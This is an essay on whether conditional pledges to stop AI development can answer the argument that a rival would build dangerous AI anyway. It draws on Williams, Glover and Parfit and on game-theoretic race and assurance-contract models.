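# Conditional commitments as an answer to "someone else will do it anyway"

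## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

A conditional pledge is a promise to act, or to hold back, only if named others do the same. States make such pledges in arms control, and people worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed them for the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Leaders of several of these companies say the technology could do catastrophic harm, but they still build it. They justify this partly by saying that a rival would build it if they did not. When every company reasons this way, each one's prediction about the others comes true. An offer to stop if the others stop is meant to change that prediction, and its chance of success depends on how good the companies' argument is.

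The argument is much older than AI. Philosophers went over it closely in the 1970s and 1980s, often with weapons research as the example. Replaceability reasoning, as it may be called, is the argument that an act makes no difference, or is permissible, because someone else would do it otherwise. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. If I hold back, someone else will do it.
2. So my holding back changes nothing.
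3. So I may go ahead.

Each "so" depends on an assumption. Line 2 follows from line 1 only if the replacement does the same thing, about as soon and with the same results, and my refusal has no other effects. Line 3 follows from line 2 only if an act that makes nothing worse cannot be wrong. Philosophers have mostly disputed these two assumptions rather than the forecast in line 1. With AI, the forecast needs closer examination because the people whose actions it predicts are making the same forecast.

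### Three versions

People who use the argument switch between three versions of it. In the equal-replacement version, the rival would do just as much harm, so going ahead is no worse than refusing. In the worse-replacement version, the rival would do more harm, so going ahead can seem like a duty. In the costly-restraint version, the person who refuses loses income, influence or a place in the market and gets nothing in return.

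Sam Altman used the worse-replacement version before he co-founded OpenAI. In a May 25, 2015 email to Elon Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against the company, he wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made the same argument in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, writing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than less careful ones.

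A little arithmetic separates the versions. Let *H* be the harm if I do the work, *D* the extra harm if my rival does it instead, *c* the cost to me of holding back, and *p* the chance that nobody does the work if I hold back, with harms and costs in the same units. Going ahead brings harm *H*. Holding back brings an expected loss of (1 − *p*)(*H* + *D*) + *c*. Holding back is therefore better only if

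*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D* + *c*.

If the replacement would do equal harm and the developer loses nothing by refusing, *D* and *c* are both zero, and any chance of preventing the work is a reason to hold back. But suppose the developer still loses nothing by refusing and sees a 5 per cent chance that doing so would end the work. It should go ahead if its rival would do just 6 per cent more harm. The worse-replacement version of the argument depends heavily on the developer's own estimate of that small difference, and the developer has a stake in the answer.

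### George the chemist

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of a worse replacement in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart). George has just finished a chemistry doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such research. The chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and would pursue the work more zealously. The chemist has approached George partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

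All three versions apply to George, since the laboratory will carry on without him, his replacement would be worse, and his family would suffer if he refused. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare that results, would tell him to take the job and, according to Williams, would find the answer obvious. Williams objected to this reasoning, though he did not claim that George must refuse. If only outcomes count, George is just as responsible for what the zealous chemist does in his absence as for anything he does himself. Williams called this doctrine negative responsibility and thought it left no room for the idea that people have a special responsibility for their own acts.

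In Williams's companion example, a captain is about to have a soldier shoot twenty captives, and offers to release nineteen if a visitor called Jim will shoot one. Williams wrote that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. The deaths would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but Jim would not make the soldier fire, and the soldier has intentions of his own. A company that continues after a rival has stopped is in the soldier's position, and cannot shift its responsibility to the rival.

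Williams also asked whether George's choice might influence anyone by example. He thought not, because George holds no public position and other people had probably already made up their minds. Neither reason applies to a leading AI developer. Its competitors, its employees and several governments watch its decisions, and if the competitors mean what they say about being forced to race, their own choices depend on what it does.

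### What is left when one refusal changes nothing

Jonathan Glover discussed the argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He began with a weapons scientist who admits that his country would do better to leave such research alone, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he does not. Glover observed that if this excuse is good enough, it is hard to think of a job it would not cover, because there is always another applicant to be a hired killer or camp guard. Yet he thought the argument was very hard to fault for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he was inclined to do.

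Glover first separated the argument that someone else will do it anyway from the argument that one person's contribution is too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits descend on a village and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later, troubled by conscience, they return and each takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so no bandit does anyone noticeable harm, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, which he called the principle of divisibility. If a hundred similar acts together make a noticeable difference, each person who does one has caused a hundredth of that difference.

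AI developers face two arguments that are easy to confuse: that someone else will do the work anyway, and that one company's contribution is too small to matter. If one more company at the frontier makes the whole field move a little faster, through its research and the commercial pressure it puts on the others, it has contributed a share of any resulting harm, and the principle of divisibility counts that share against it. Even people who defend Anthropic's decision to compete have conceded that it speeds up the field to some degree. Replaceability can excuse only the harm that would happen without the company.

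The usual retort to "someone else will do it" is "what if everyone did that?" Glover thought little of it. He drew on the philosopher David Lyons, who had argued that a full description of an act must include whatever affects its results. For the weapons scientist, that includes the fact that someone else is ready to take the job. The question then becomes what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted such a post whenever another would take it if he refused, and the answer is the one the scientist gave at the start. Forbidding him to consider other people's conduct would avoid this result, but it would make the test dangerous to follow. A state in a balance of terror that ignored the likely reactions of other states might conclude that it ought to disarm, and if it disarmed alone it might be destroyed. A conditional pledge avoids this danger because the state promises to disarm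 only if the others do.

Glover put more trust in side effects. A scientist who turns the job down can look for more useful research, which the other candidates might never have considered. Taking the job would give the field some standing among colleagues who respect him, and refusing it on principle would take some away. A candidate who merely loses the job to him will complain about the shortage of posts but do nothing to discredit the work. Refusing also leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover thought people often underrate one kind of side effect, which he called a spiral, as when fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, and so fewer still will buy it. Because nobody can predict precisely where a spiral will begin or how fast it will run, it is as hard to dismiss the effect of a single refusal as it is to rely on it.

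Glover accepted that side effects might favour taking the job for a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects, but added that Bertrand Russell's case would have been different. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, summarises his position as the view that an act is not wrong if it makes no difference once every side effect has been counted. Glover had little sympathy for someone who refuses anyway to keep his own hands clean, because other people will probably suffer as a result.

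The head of a frontier AI company is much closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist. Critics of Anthropic rely on this when they predict that closing the company for fear of causing human extinction would shock the public and its competitors' staff. Its defenders expect the other laboratories to carry on much as before. No frontier developer has closed for that reason, so both predictions are guesses.

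### Harm that several people do together

Derek Parfit accepted much of the factual side of replaceability reasoning but disputed the moral step. In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he proposed that an act harms someone only if that person ends up worse off than if the agent had acted otherwise. The rule seems right for good deeds. Suppose I can save either J's life or K's arm, and I know that someone else will certainly save J if I don't, while nobody else can help K. I should save K's arm, and replaceability reasoning is a sensible way to decide where my help is needed.

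In Parfit's first case, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, meaning that it has more than one sufficient cause. Given that Y shoots, X's shot leaves the man no worse off, and the same is true of Y's shot given that X shoots. So on Parfit's definition neither of them harms him, and anyone who looks only at the effects of single acts must conclude that two murderers did nothing wrong. Parfit kept the definition and added a second principle, that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

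The acts need not be simultaneous. In Parfit's next case, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that would cause a painful death within minutes, but Y preempts the poison by killing the victim painlessly before it takes effect. Again, neither man on his own makes the victim worse off overall, and Parfit held that both act wrongly because together they make him worse off.

Parfit then changed one detail. X administers the poison as before, but now Y can save a second person's life by an act that unavoidably also kills the victim, immediately and painlessly. Knowing that the victim is about to die anyway, Y goes ahead. Parfit thought that Y does just what he ought to do and that X is the real murderer. To explain why Y no longer acts wrongly, he defined the group that together does harm as the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all chosen otherwise.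 When Y kills only because X has already given the poison, that group is X alone, because Y would not have killed the victim otherwise. When Y intends to kill the victim regardless, the group includes both X and Y, because both would have to choose otherwise to prevent the death.

A developer who says "others are about to build this, and we will at least build it more safely" is claiming to be in Y's position in this last case. The claim would be fair if some rival were in X's position and would go ahead whatever anyone else did. But if five developers could each cause the harm alone, and each goes ahead because of the other four, then all five are claiming Y's position even though none of them is in X's. The harm would be avoided only if all five acted differently, so by Parfit's definition all five belong to the group that causes it.

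He later took back the appeal to sets of acts. In *What We Together Do*, a draft he marked as very rough, Parfit (1988) argued that the gunmen act wrongly together but that neither does so individually, judging by the facts alone. Whether each man is to blame depends on what he had reason to believe. Parfit then considered a variant, very close to the AI case, in which each man shoots only because he believes the other is about to. If they agreed on this beforehand, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because that made the other likely to shoot. Without an agreement, everyone ought to hold back if doing so requires no sacrifice and there is the slightest chance that enough others will too, since holding back cannot make matters worse and may make them better. If there is no such chance, one has to consider motives. Where holding back does require a sacrifice, a person who does so alone makes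 the outcome slightly worse.

So the withdrawal helps a developer less than it may seem to. It removes the charge of belonging to a guilty set, but leaves open how certain the forecast in line 1 is. *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* already warned against rounding small chances to zero. Parfit used an estimate that one voter in a large, marginal American state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would benefit two hundred million people, the expected benefit of the vote is twice the average benefit per person, which can easily outweigh the trouble of voting. Developers who speak of risks to everyone alive cannot ignore a 1 per cent chance that their rivals would follow them. By the same rule, they must count small chances that a reckless rival would get ahead.

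### When every developer reasons this way

In mutual replaceability, each of several actors proceeds because it expects the others to. This can happen among companies and states, and among AI agents that share an environment. Each actor may be right about the others. Suppose the managers of company A say that B and C will carry on if A stops, and B's managers say the same of A and C. Both are right, but B and C will carry on because they have accepted the same argument about A, so A's managers have helped create the fact they cite in their defence. George's position was different, because the zealous chemist wanted the post for reasons unrelated to George.

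This circle involves no fallacy. Parfit explained that what you do is part of my circumstances when I ask what I should do, but not when I ask what we should do. Suppose that two people produce the best outcome if both hold back, the second-best if both go ahead, and the worst if only one holds back. If you are going ahead, I do best to go ahead too, and you can say the same about me. Each of us has then acted rightly given what the other did, even though together we have done worse than we could.

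This circularity does not refute the premise for one developer acting alone. If four competitors will continue whatever the fifth does, the fifth prevents nothing by stopping, and it may leave the field to less careful developers. But if the competitors continue because they expect each other to, a promise might change what they do. George could not have kept his rival out of the job by offering to refuse it if the rival did too, because the rival had no wish to refuse. A developer that would rather not race, and races only because the others do, has good reason to accept such an offer.

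Public statements cannot establish how many developers fit that description, because a company may blame its competitors when it would go ahead regardless, for the revenue or because its managers think the danger is slight. If even one such company is capable enough, the premise that someone else will do it anyway is true for all the others, whatever they promise each other. Suppose instead that two developers are each racing only because of the other. If one halts, and the second sees the halt and believes it, the second loses its reason to race. The first developer was then what game theorists call pivotal, and its managers were wrong to think that holding back would change nothing. If the halt is secret or not believed, the second developer carries on and the premise stays true.

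## How a promise conditional on others changes the argument

A promise can make a rival pivotal without changing what either developer stands to gain or lose from the technology. In this example with invented numbers, developers A and B each decide whether to build a dangerous AI system or refrain. Each loses 10 whether one or both build. A developer that builds alone gains *g*, and if both build, each gains 2. The table lists A's result first and B's second.

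| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −10, *g* − 10 |
| **A builds** | *g* − 10, −10 | −8, −8 |

Suppose *g* is 4. If B refrains, A gets 0 by refraining and −6 by building. If B builds, A gets −10 by refraining and −8 by building. Each does best by doing what the other does, and both prefer the outcome in which neither builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

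If *g* rises to 12, A gets 2 for building alone, 0 if both refrain, −8 if both build and −10 for refraining alone. Each player is better off by 2 if it builds, whatever the other does, so both build and get −8, though both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one kind to the other at *g* = 10, where the gain from building alone just covers the builder's own loss.

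In both games, "B will do it anyway" is a good reason for A to build if it is true. A then loses 10 whatever it does, so only the gain of 2 affects its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this cancellation central to its model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking at most tasks. Because a catastrophe would hit every competitor, the loss cancels out of the conditions that determine who races, and fear of coming second becomes the main motive. But the loss cancels only if the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the developer chooses.

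Suppose B binds itself to refrain if and only if A refrains. Then either both refrain and get 0 each, or both build and get −8 each. A therefore refrains, even when *g* is 12, because only a developer that builds alone can collect the 12. A has become pivotal, and the premise that B will do it anyway is false. The loss of 10 no longer cancels, because it now occurs only if A builds.

If B had promised to refrain whatever A did, A would also have refrained at *g* = 4, because A prefers 0 to −6. At *g* = 12, A would have gone ahead, gaining 2 and leaving B with −10.

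B promises to build if A builds and to refrain if A refrains. B would keep the first half even without a promise, because building gets it −8 and refraining gets it −10. When *g* is 4, the game is a stag hunt and B also prefers to refrain if A does, so it only has to convince A that it will. When *g* is 12, B would rather build if A refrains, so something has to bind it to the promise. B has a reason to accept that constraint, since it gets 0 with the promise and −8 without it.

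All this assumes that B is bound by its promise and can see what A has chosen, although companies often run new models internally for some time before anyone outside hears of them. B must also be able to respond before A's lead is decisive. If A could finish and secure its 12 before B started, A would be choosing between 0 and 2, and B's promise would make no difference.

### How sure A has to be

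A developer will rarely be certain how its rival would respond. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, listed five things that make a company more likely to cooperate in a game like this one: it expects the other to cooperate, joint cooperation is worth more, it loses less by cooperating alone, it gains less by exploiting the other's restraint, and joint defection is worse. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers can change the payoffs, whereas a conditional pledge changes only how likely a company thinks the other is to cooperate.

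In a footnote, Askell and colleagues adjusted that expectation for games in which the players move in turn, splitting it into the chance that B cooperates if A does and the chance that B defects if A defects. With *g* at 12, A should refrain if these two chances add up to more than 1.2. If A puts each at 70 per cent, for example, refraining has an expected result of −3 and building one of −5. But if B will decide without regard to A, the two chances add up to exactly 1, and A should build however likely B is to refrain. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, A needs to know how far B's decision depends on A's, and learning that B is cautious by nature does not help.

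The stag hunt requires much less. With *g* at 4, A should refrain if it thinks B has more than a 25 per cent chance of refraining, even if the two decide separately.

### When both say "I will if you will"

So far only B has promised anything, while A has just acted. Suppose instead that each promises to refrain if and only if the other refrains. Both keep their word if both refrain, but also if both build, because then neither condition is met. The promises rule out one developer building alone, but they allow both 0 and −8. Two companies could sincerely exchange such promises and go on building for years.

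The heads of two leading AI companies came close to making a conditional promise at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, though he thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both may have meant it, but neither company had to change its plans, because each was waiting for a group that included the other.

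One way out is for A to hold back first, which meets the condition of B's promise. If B does not follow, A is left with −10. Another is a pledge that takes effect for everyone once enough parties have signed. A third, for AI agents, is to use programs that read each other's code before acting. In each case, the parties no longer have to rely only on guesses about what the others will do.

### A developer outside the promise

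Outsiders can also make the bargain not worth keeping. Suppose an outsider builds with probability *q* whatever A and B do. If A and B refrain, each loses 10 whenever the outsider builds, so each expects −10*q*. If they build, each still gets −8, assuming the outsider neither adds to the loss nor takes any of their gains. Restraint is therefore better for A and B only if *q* is below 0.8.

That leaves a lot of room, but how much depends on the numbers chosen. If A and B each gained 6 instead of 2 from building together, the limit would fall to 0.4. It also falls if the outsider is more reckless than they are. Suppose the outsider's system would leave everyone worse off by 15, and A and B could prevent this by building first. Restraint is then the better choice for them only if *q* is below about 0.53. This is the worse-replacement argument again, and here it has some force against a pair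 of developers who trust each other completely.

A release clause frees the parties from their promise if a rival does not observe a comparable one, which strengthens the case for restraint. If A and B can see the outsider start and can still build in time to gain their 2, they get −8 when it builds and 0 when it does not. Restraint is then the better choice at any *q* below 1. If the outsider works in secret or has too long a start, the clause helps little and the earlier limit on *q* applies again.

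*q* depends on how many outsiders there are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each of the 72 had an independent chance of only 2.2 per cent of going ahead and succeeding, *q* would reach 0.8, the point at which restraint stops being worthwhile. If only five had the computing power and staff to succeed, each could have a chance of up to 27 per cent before *q* reached that point. A promise among a few leading developers therefore becomes harder to justify as more outsiders gain the means to take their place.

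### What the race models add

In the example, the players have only two choices and equal skill. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that cannot stop but can decide how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

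Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. If a team trims its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. Against that, it adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

with complete safety as the ceiling. For two teams at maximum enmity, with *μ* equal to 1, the safety level is 0.5 and a disaster is as likely as not. With five teams the risk is 80 per cent. Halve the enmity and the risk with two teams vanishes, because a rival's success is no longer bad enough to gamble over.

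In this model, letting two teams at maximum enmity see each other's capability raises the risk of disaster from one in two to two in three, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Conditional pledges also require each side to watch the other, but they depend on knowing what the rival is doing, while the added risk in the model comes from knowing how close the rival is. An inspector could in principle report that a company has stopped without reporting how good its models are.

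Armstrong and colleagues mentioned agreements only briefly, as a way for teams to escape an especially dangerous equilibrium. In their model, if a binding agreement made every team match the others' safety level, no team could improve its chance of winning by cutting its own, so all would choose complete safety.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste, the countries tend to accelerate. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one of the two will develop AGI, which is line 1 of the replaceability argument, so it leaves out the case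 in which both hold back and nobody builds it.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when a state would pause work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every economically relevant domain. Their preprint, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute among others, uses four parameters: the capability gap between a leader and a laggard, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the system, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all. Pausing here means proceeding with maximum safety, so one state still wins even when both pause. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses accepts none, but it is slower and so less likely to win.

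A state will pause beside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)] × (1 − *P*) − 1.

*C* is the cost of losing control, in units where a safe win is worth 1. *W* is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), and *s* is the safety level of a state that races (0.85). *σ* is the uncertainty, and *P* is the state's chance of winning when both behave alike. A second formula gives the higher *C* at which a state will pause even if its rival races.

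When two evenly matched states compete for a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) under low uncertainty (*σ* = 0.1), their choices depend on the ratio of how bad losing control would be to how good a safe win would be. Below a ratio of about 1.6, both race. Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each does what it expects the other to do, as in a stag hunt. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these limits to roughly 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. A fourth outcome appears when one side is well ahead. If its lead gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning, then at ratios between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does.

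The preprint names these four outcomes but does not analyse promises to match a rival's conduct. The effect of such promises still follows from its equations. Each state has the same odds of winning whether both pause or both race, so replacing a mutual race with a mutual pause only removes the risk of catastrophe, and both states prefer the pause at every setting.

| Outcome | What the states do | What a binding promise to match would add |
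|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Nothing |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Assurance that a pause will be mutual |
| Preemption | Both race | A reason to pause that neither had before |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, the laggard races | A reason for the laggard to pause |

In Subversion, the leader has the reverse of B's difficulty in keeping the promise. It has no trouble pausing while the laggard pauses, but it would also rather pause while the laggard races, so the laggard has little reason to believe the leader's threat to start again.

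Aditya Sinha, a columnist for The New Indian Express, read Amodei's September 2026 essay calling for slower AI development as a case of Subversion, because Amodei assumes that China will not stop and asks for export controls to keep it behind. According to Sinha, the preprint finds that Subversion ends when the laggard grows more afraid of catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls. Roussel and colleagues do not say this, but their formula suggests it, since a wider gap raises the cost at which the laggard would agree to pause.

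The exact limits deserve little weight because the 15 per cent figure is an estimate drawn from surveys of AI researchers, and the game has two players and a single round. More players would probably leave less room for a pause, a limitation acknowledged in the preprint. The preprint's argument that this room is growing is based on opinion polls, open letters and new government safety institutes, which are evidence of rising concern but not of what a government would give up. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

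Real developers choose repeatedly and can react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms scale up their technology until each decides to stop for good. Each firm weighs the percentage by which another step would raise its profits if its rival stood still against the chance that the step would destroy both businesses. Once the risk is larger, a firm would stop even if it were alone in the race. So if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, the first to stop at that point can count on the second to follow, and neither goes further. Self-interest then provides the assurance that B's promise gave. But if firms learn of a stop too slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, racing until disaster can become self-sustaining.

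In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium among strategies that depend only on the current state of the firms and safety research. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, so the circularity of "I will if you will" remains even when firms watch each other continuously. Faster safety research widens the range of risk in which pacing can last, but never removes the racing equilibrium altogether. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models for a while. The firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the wider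 harm would make restraint easier.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence on how people behave in such games. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but also a growing risk, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe play, and attitudes to risk alone did not explain it. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what others are doing. But each player's risk depended only on their own choices, so participants could not protect each other by holding back, as A and B can.

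### Whether it is a race at all

Journalists and developers tend to assume that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to solve than a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma and reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. The petition cited intense competitive pressure as the reason no company could slow down alone. But that pressure also exists in a stag hunt, where a developer also does worse by refraining alone. Showing that the game is a prisoner's dilemma would require evidence that a developer would still want to build if all its rivals had stopped.

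A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when the race would be a stag hunt. If nobody builds, nothing changes. A sole builder wins if it keeps control of its AI and causes doom if it does not. Building alone is then worth it only if the risk of doom is below a threshold, which equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from doom. The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. At any higher risk, the game is a stag hunt. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, so on the first of these valuations they should already prefer a mutual pause to building alone.

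How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the crossover, and the post uses this against people who cite the danger of a rival's victory. But it does affect how much a developer must trust its rival before pausing. Suppose the risk of doom is 20 per cent, the odds of winning are even, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer should pause once it thinks its rival has more than a 44 per cent chance of pausing. If losing is five times as bad, that threshold rises to 71 per cent. Someone who dreads a rival's victory can therefore accept that this is a stag hunt and still have reason to build.

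A reader of the post objected that victory might be as good as doom would be bad, especially for someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. That would put the crossover near 50 per cent, and the situation would again be a prisoner's dilemma under most estimates of the risk.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also argue that a race to superintelligence between states is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They add that no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, a treaty could not solve a prisoner's dilemma with stakes that high, because no penalty would outweigh the temptation to defect. A treaty would have an easier task in a stag hunt, where it only needs to give each party enough assurance that the others will cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025),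 in *Against racing to AGI*, also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They argue that its defenders may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, goes further and doubts that going fast is in anyone's interest. In a 2023 article for TIME, she argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), she imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers are inside. The cities' haste shows only that they believe they are in a race, so it is no evidence that the first city to get a horse inside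 will be better off.

Whether this removes the need for promises depends on how much danger a second builder adds. If each horse endangers only the city that takes it in, a city should leave its own outside, whatever its neighbours do. In the two-developer example, one system is enough to do all the damage, so A still gains 2 by building once B has built. But if a second system raised each developer's loss by more than 2, A would do better to refrain even after B had built, and "B will do it anyway" would no longer justify building. The LessWrong post assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome. Its author accepted in the comments that if a later system could also cause doom, mutual restraint could be the only equilibrium in the upper part of the risk range. Developers who cite each other's recklessness rarely explain why one more system would add so little risk.

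The commercial benefit of being first is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues noted that latecomers to a market can use the pioneer's research and learn more about demand and regulation before committing, and that some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh the benefits of being first. Their own analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

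Developers may also have different payoffs. Grace pointed out in TIME that researchers and investors in pursuit of fame and fortune may care about winning far more than the public does. In the example, each developer would then have its own *g*. Suppose A's is 4 and B's is 12. B would build if it took A's choice as fixed. But A will copy whatever B does out of self-interest, even without a promise. If B knows this, and knows that A will see its choice and respond in time, B is choosing between 0 and −8 and should refrain. A developer that would stop if the others did can therefore restrain a more ambitious rival, as long as the rival believes it and cannot build in secret.

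## Threshold pledges and how they get started

Two developers who tell each other "I'll stop if you stop" may both keep building while each waits for the other. A threshold pledge avoids this by taking effect once a set number of parties have made it. All of them must then act, so nobody has to move first. If nobody has to pay or act when the number falls short, the pledge is an assurance contract.

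The organiser of a threshold pledge publishes its terms: what each signatory will do, how many signatures (or how much money) the plan needs, and a deadline. People sign, but nobody owes anything before the deadline. If the total has reached the threshold by then, every signatory must do what they promised. Otherwise the contract lapses, and anyone who put money down gets it back. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way.

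### All ten or nothing

Suppose ten parties can each give up 10 to take a step, and each gains 20 only if all ten take it. Without a contract, a party that acts while another holds out loses 10. A contract that binds only once all ten have signed removes that risk. If any other party refuses, a signatory ends up with 0, the same as if it had refused. If the other nine sign, signing brings a net gain of 10 and refusing brings 0.

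Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, but it is better only for someone who thinks the other nine might all sign. There are 1,024 possible combinations of signatures and refusals. In 1,014 of them, nobody could gain by changing only their own choice, and the contract lapses in 1,013 of those.

*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) uses a flood to explain the difficulty. A town needs a dike six feet high, and a lower one would be useless. If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people turn up at the town hall, nobody wastes effort on half a dike, but each resident can still stay at home and hope that the others build it. If the mayor insists that everyone must help, a single absence means a flood, so even selfish residents have a reason to come, provided they expect everybody else to. But walking to the town hall takes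 effort, and anyone who expects even one person to stay at home will stay at home too. The plan can therefore fail just because residents expect it to.

Signing a pledge to pause AI development might also alarm a company's investors, even if the pledge never took effect. Suppose that signing lowers each of the ten parties' payoffs by 0.5. A party should then sign only if it sees more than a 5 per cent chance that all nine others will. If the nine decide independently, each has to be about 72 per cent likely to sign for the chance to reach 5 per cent.

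### Paying people to sign

Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, adds a promise from the organiser to pay every signatory a small sum if too few people sign. With a payment of 1, and leaving aside any cost of signing, the choice in the ten-party example becomes:

| | The other nine all sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 10 | 1 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is now strictly better whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant choice. Even someone who expects the contract to fail will sign, in order to collect the 1. But if everyone signs, the contract succeeds and the organiser pays nothing. Tabarrok likened this to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run without ever paying out, because depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to rush to withdraw it. The payment only has to exceed the cost of signing,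 so 1 is enough if signing costs 0.5.

In the example, the organiser can lose at most 9, when nine parties sign and one refuses. The organiser in Tabarrok's model is an entrepreneur who charges each signatory a fee when the contract succeeds. A pause among AI companies would need a government or a foundation to take the risk, and the payment offered to signatories would have to be large enough to matter to companies with billions of dollars at stake.

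That loss is likely if the organiser has misjudged what the parties want. A party that would gain only 8 from joint action, at a cost of 10, will refuse if it expects the others to sign, and the organiser will owe 1 to each party that signed. Tabarrok also analysed groups whose members' valuations are private. If the valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a profit-seeking organiser would set the threshold at about half the group, and in a large group the contract would succeed only about half the time. A LessWrong post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts cannot raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who are certain to value the good above some minimum. AI developers disagree about how dangerous their work is, and a developer that wants concessions in return for a pause has a reason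 to understate how much it values a pause.

*Making Markets Work Better* (Cato Unbound, 2017), Tabarrok's introduction to the idea for general readers, suggests that such contracts could pay for bridges, harbours and canals, but that fleets and armies may need different institutions. An agreement among rivals to stop building AI is more like arms control than like paying for a bridge.

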